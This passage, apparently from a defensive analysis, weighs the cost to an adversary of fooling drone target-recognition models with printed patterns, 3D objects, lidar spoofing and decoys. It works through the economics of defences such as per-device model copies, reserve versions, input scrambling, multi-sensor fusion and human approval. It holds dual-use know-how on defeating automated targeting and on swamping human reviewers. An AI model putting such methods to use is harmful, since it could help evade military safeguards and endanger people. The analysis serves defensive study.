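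Two later studies assumed an attacker who had extracted the model from one device. In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested existing defences and found that only retraining with different settings gave effective protection, which they considered too costly. Their own method adds redundant parts to each copy, alters the weights and rearranges the layers. It stopped 49 per cent of attacks on average. In *Mind Your Boundaries*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) treated each row of weights as a vector and added noise to its direction while keeping its length. This stopped 69 per cent of attacks, compared with 22 per cent for the best earlier method, and lowered ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point.

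If the remaining 31 per cent carried over to every other drone, the deceiver would gain about $15,700 per truck and make a profit of $10.2 million from 1,000 trucks. The defence would cut his profit by more than three quarters, and he would do better with decoys.

In a war, the deceiver would also have many copies to study. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* warns that an attacker could reconstruct the original model by comparing devices. If each copy is the original plus independent noise, averaging 25 copies reduces the noise to about a fifth. The deceiver could also compute one pattern that fools many copies at once. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), attackers trained several models of their own, which raised their success against a hidden model almost to the level of a direct attack.

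Computing time is a smaller obstacle than testing. In the 2021 experiment, training each copy separately took 3,800 seconds. At that rate, 10,000 copies would take about 440 days on one machine, or four and a half days on a hundred. A military detector would take longer to train. But engineers who now test one file would have to decide how many of the 10,000 to test in flight, and a fault found in one drone might not appear in the next.

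### Keeping models in reserve

A reserve model reduces N because the side using the models can switch to it after losing a copy of the current one. In the earlier test by Zhang and colleagues at RAND, however, dividing the training pictures among three models made each of them easier to attack. The researchers recommend such reserves only when the model is very likely to be stolen.

*Post-breach Recovery* (2022) trains every version on all the task pictures instead of dividing them, and adds a different set of irrelevant pictures each time. For instance, a version that classifies everyday objects might also learn from pictures of road signs. The extra pictures change which small alterations fool the model.

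Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, choose the extra pictures more carefully. They train 50 candidates, attack each one using all the versions that have already leaked, and make the one that resists best the next version. On everyday objects, accuracy averaged 91.4 per cent, compared with 92.1 per cent for an ordinary model. An attack computed on one version worked on another 19 per cent of the time.

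The protection weakened as more versions leaked. Attacks computed jointly from the first seven versions succeeded against the eighth 75.2 per cent of the time. A filter that recognises attacks aimed at earlier versions reduced this to 22.5 per cent. In the truck example, a deceiver who had captured seven versions would need 135 trucks to recover the cost of a new $5 million pattern, or 466 if the drones had the filter.

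Ding and colleagues assume that the owner notices each leak. An army could treat every drone lost over enemy territory as a leak, but it would then use up its reserves quickly. Training 50 candidates also takes about 50 times as much computing as training one. The deceiver has no reason to remove his old sheets. If they still work 19 per cent as well against the new version, each brings in $9,500 at no further printing cost.

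### Changing the picture before it reaches the model

The side fielding the model can also scramble each picture in a secret way and train the model on scrambled pictures. A deceiver who doesn't know how the pixels are scrambled can't easily calculate which ones to change. Zhang and colleagues at RAND tried shuffling the pixels and found that attacks became much less effective, but the model's accuracy fell by 20 per cent even without an attack. Image models detect edges and shapes from neighbouring pixels, and shuffling breaks these up.

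That loss could outweigh the benefit. If a drone's detector missed 20 more trucks in every hundred, 200 of the 1,000 trucks would escape without carrying any pattern, which would be worth $20 million to the deceiver. The scrambling arrangement is also hard to keep secret, since the drone's own computer has to apply it. If all drones used the same arrangement, a deceiver who recovered it once would know it for the whole fleet. Scrambling therefore raises the discovery cost but not the printing cost.

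Resizing pictures is a gentler defense. The RAND team suggests running several models on larger and smaller versions of each picture and comparing the results. The team expects that a patch would almost never succeed at every size, but did not test this. A deceiver could try to compute a pattern that works at several sizes, but he can't restore detail that has shrunk below one pixel.

If an army can afford only one model, the team recommends one that recognises vehicles when they are as small as possible in the picture. Each use of the attack then costs more, because the pattern has to be large enough to affect the model from the same distance. By the proportional rule from the Jeep trial, a one-metre sheet that stops working at 100 feet would have to be four metres wide to work up to 400 feet, which is wider than a truck.

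### A second kind of sensor

A printed sheet that confuses an ordinary camera does not change a truck's heat or radar echo. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, lists printed patches against cameras, laser pulses that create false points in lidar data, and metal-foil objects against radar. A deceiver facing several sensors may therefore have to pay for several physical effects on every truck.

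Suppose the drones have thermal cameras as well as ordinary ones, and each truck needs a $5,000 heat screen that works half the time. The cost per use rises to $5,500. If the drone reports a truck that either sensor detects, and the two sensors fail independently, the truck's chance of hiding falls to 25 per cent. The deceiver's profit drops from $44.5 million to $14.5 million. If the drones also had radar, and a $2,000 treatment defeated it half the time, the deceiver would only break even, before counting the cost of developing the screen and the radar treatment.

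The result depends on how the software combines the sensors' readings. In the table, the deceiver can fool each of three sensors half the time, whether he is hiding a truck or showing a decoy.

| When the software reports a target | Chance that a hidden truck escapes | Chance that a decoy is reported |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor detects it | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| At least two sensors detect it | 50% | 50% |
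| All three sensors detect it | 87.5% | 12.5% |

A strict rule makes decoys expensive, because a dummy needs the right heat and radar echo as well as the right shape, but it lets a truck hide by defeating a single sensor. A loose rule makes hiding harder, because the truck must defeat every sensor, but a plain dummy that fools the ordinary camera half the time would still earn the deceiver $40 million. The fielding side could use the loose rule to find possible targets and then check each one more carefully before attacking, although this takes time.

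Extra sensors are also expensive on weapons that fly only once. A thermal camera, at the $300 assumed earlier, would raise the price of a $400 drone by 75%. An army might do better to put the cameras on reusable scout drones that find targets for the single-use drones.

### When sensors fail together

The calculation above assumed independent failures. Zhang and colleagues at RAND question that assumption, citing an Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crossing. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, but the camera did not detect her until two seconds before impact.

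In the last 5.6 seconds, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it registered her as a new object and discarded the record of her movement. It also treated anything in its "other" category as stationary. Without a continuous track, it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

The RAND team concludes that two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. A case that is unusual for one sensor can be unusual for another, especially if similar neural networks interpret their data. But the software had evidently detected something in the road for several seconds, so much of the fault lay in how it used the sensors' data. The investigators reported that Uber's later version, which kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, would have prevented the collision.

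Nobody was trying to deceive the car, so the crash can't show how often a deceiver could defeat several sensors. But it suggests an easier method than hiding the truck from every sensor, which the deceiver would not have to do if a pattern made the truck's label flicker and the software then lost the track. All drones with the same tracking program would share that flaw, even if their recognition models differed. The RAND team recommends software that matches each new detection to objects it has already tracked, whatever their current label.

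### One object against several sensors

Recent experiments show that a deceiver may not need a separate trick for each sensor. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes 3D-printed objects from 2021 that fooled both a camera and a lidar, and evaded every detector tested that combined the two. A 2024 study used a single object against camera, lidar and radar. One object can work against several sensors because its shape affects both how it looks and how it reflects laser light or radar.

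Extra sensors hurt the deceiver much less when one object can defeat them all. Such an object keeps some of the advantages of reuse, since he pays for the design once and can make copies, though each copy would take more material and work than a printed sheet. If a copy cost $3,000 and defeated all three sensors half the time, he would make $42 million from 1,000 trucks, almost as much as he made when the drones had only one camera.

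Another attack in the survey sent false laser signals to the lidar alone and defeated all eight perception programs tested, including some that also used a camera. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also examines attacks on one sensor at a time, to trace how the damage spreads through a system that combines two. If a program relies too heavily on one sensor, an attacker may gain more by fooling that sensor than by attacking the others.

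These attacks were designed to fool cars, which carry lidar and detect obstacles at road distances. A drone with ordinary and thermal cameras looks at a truck from much further away, and a pattern that fooled both cameras would have to control the truck's heat as well as its colours. The experiments are good evidence that sensors can share a weakness, but they don't show how much it would cost to exploit one in a drone.

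### What can a person catch?

Human approval works well against patterns that only a model would mistake for a target. If a painted sheet makes the software report a tank, a person looking at the picture will see a sheet, and p falls almost to zero. But a good dummy may fool the person too. When a pilot chooses the targets, paint meant to fool a model can even make a truck easier to find.

Checking takes time, however. If the drones flagged 2,000 objects a day and each check took 30 seconds, the reviewers would have nearly 17 hours of work a day. A deceiver could try to swamp them with false targets until they ignored the software. Zhang and colleagues at RAND note that the false alarms would also give engineers examples for retraining, so the tactic might not work for long.

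Reviewers may also stop looking carefully. Feldman and colleagues argue that people who use an automated system every day gradually hand responsibility to it and turn their attention elsewhere. They cite Patriot air-defence missiles in Iraq, where trust in the system contributed to attacks on friendly forces. Requiring a person to approve each attack doesn't guarantee that they will examine each picture.

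People would have to watch video in which the software found no target to catch a truck that a pattern has hidden from the model. Fifty drones flying two hours a day would produce 100 hours of this video daily, which would take 13 people a full working day to watch. Watching a random 1 per cent would take only an hour and would reduce how long the exploit works, but it would not recover the trucks that had already escaped.

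### Which defences raise the cost of each use?

Of these defences, only extra sensors and detection from further away directly raise m, because they force the deceiver to do more to every truck. Secrecy and scrambling mainly raise F. Reserve models reduce N and make the deceiver pay F again. Diverse models and individual copies do not change the cost of printing, but they lower p unless the deceiver pays to discover more patterns.

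The table compares them in the truck example. It counts only the original $5 million discovery cost, except where the defence doubles it, and assumes that each sensor needs a separate treatment.

| Defence | Deceiver's margin per truck | Trucks needed to recover discovery cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $49,500 | 102 |
| Human approval of flagged targets only | $49,500 | 102 |
| Reserve model | $49,500 until the switch | 102 before the switch |
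| Secrecy or scrambling that doubles F | $49,500 | 203 |
| Thermal camera | $19,500 | 257 |
| Individual copies, 31% carry-over | $15,160 | 330 |
| Thermal camera and radar | $5,000 | 1,000 |
| Ten models with no shared flaws | $4,500 | 1,112 |
| Individual copies, 0.5% carry-over | Loss of $250 | Never |

A deceiver with 10,000 trucks would still make $40 million against ten unrelated models and $45 million against the three sensors. To stop him regardless of fleet size, the fielding side would need 100 unrelated models, or sensors that forced him to spend at least $12,500 per truck.
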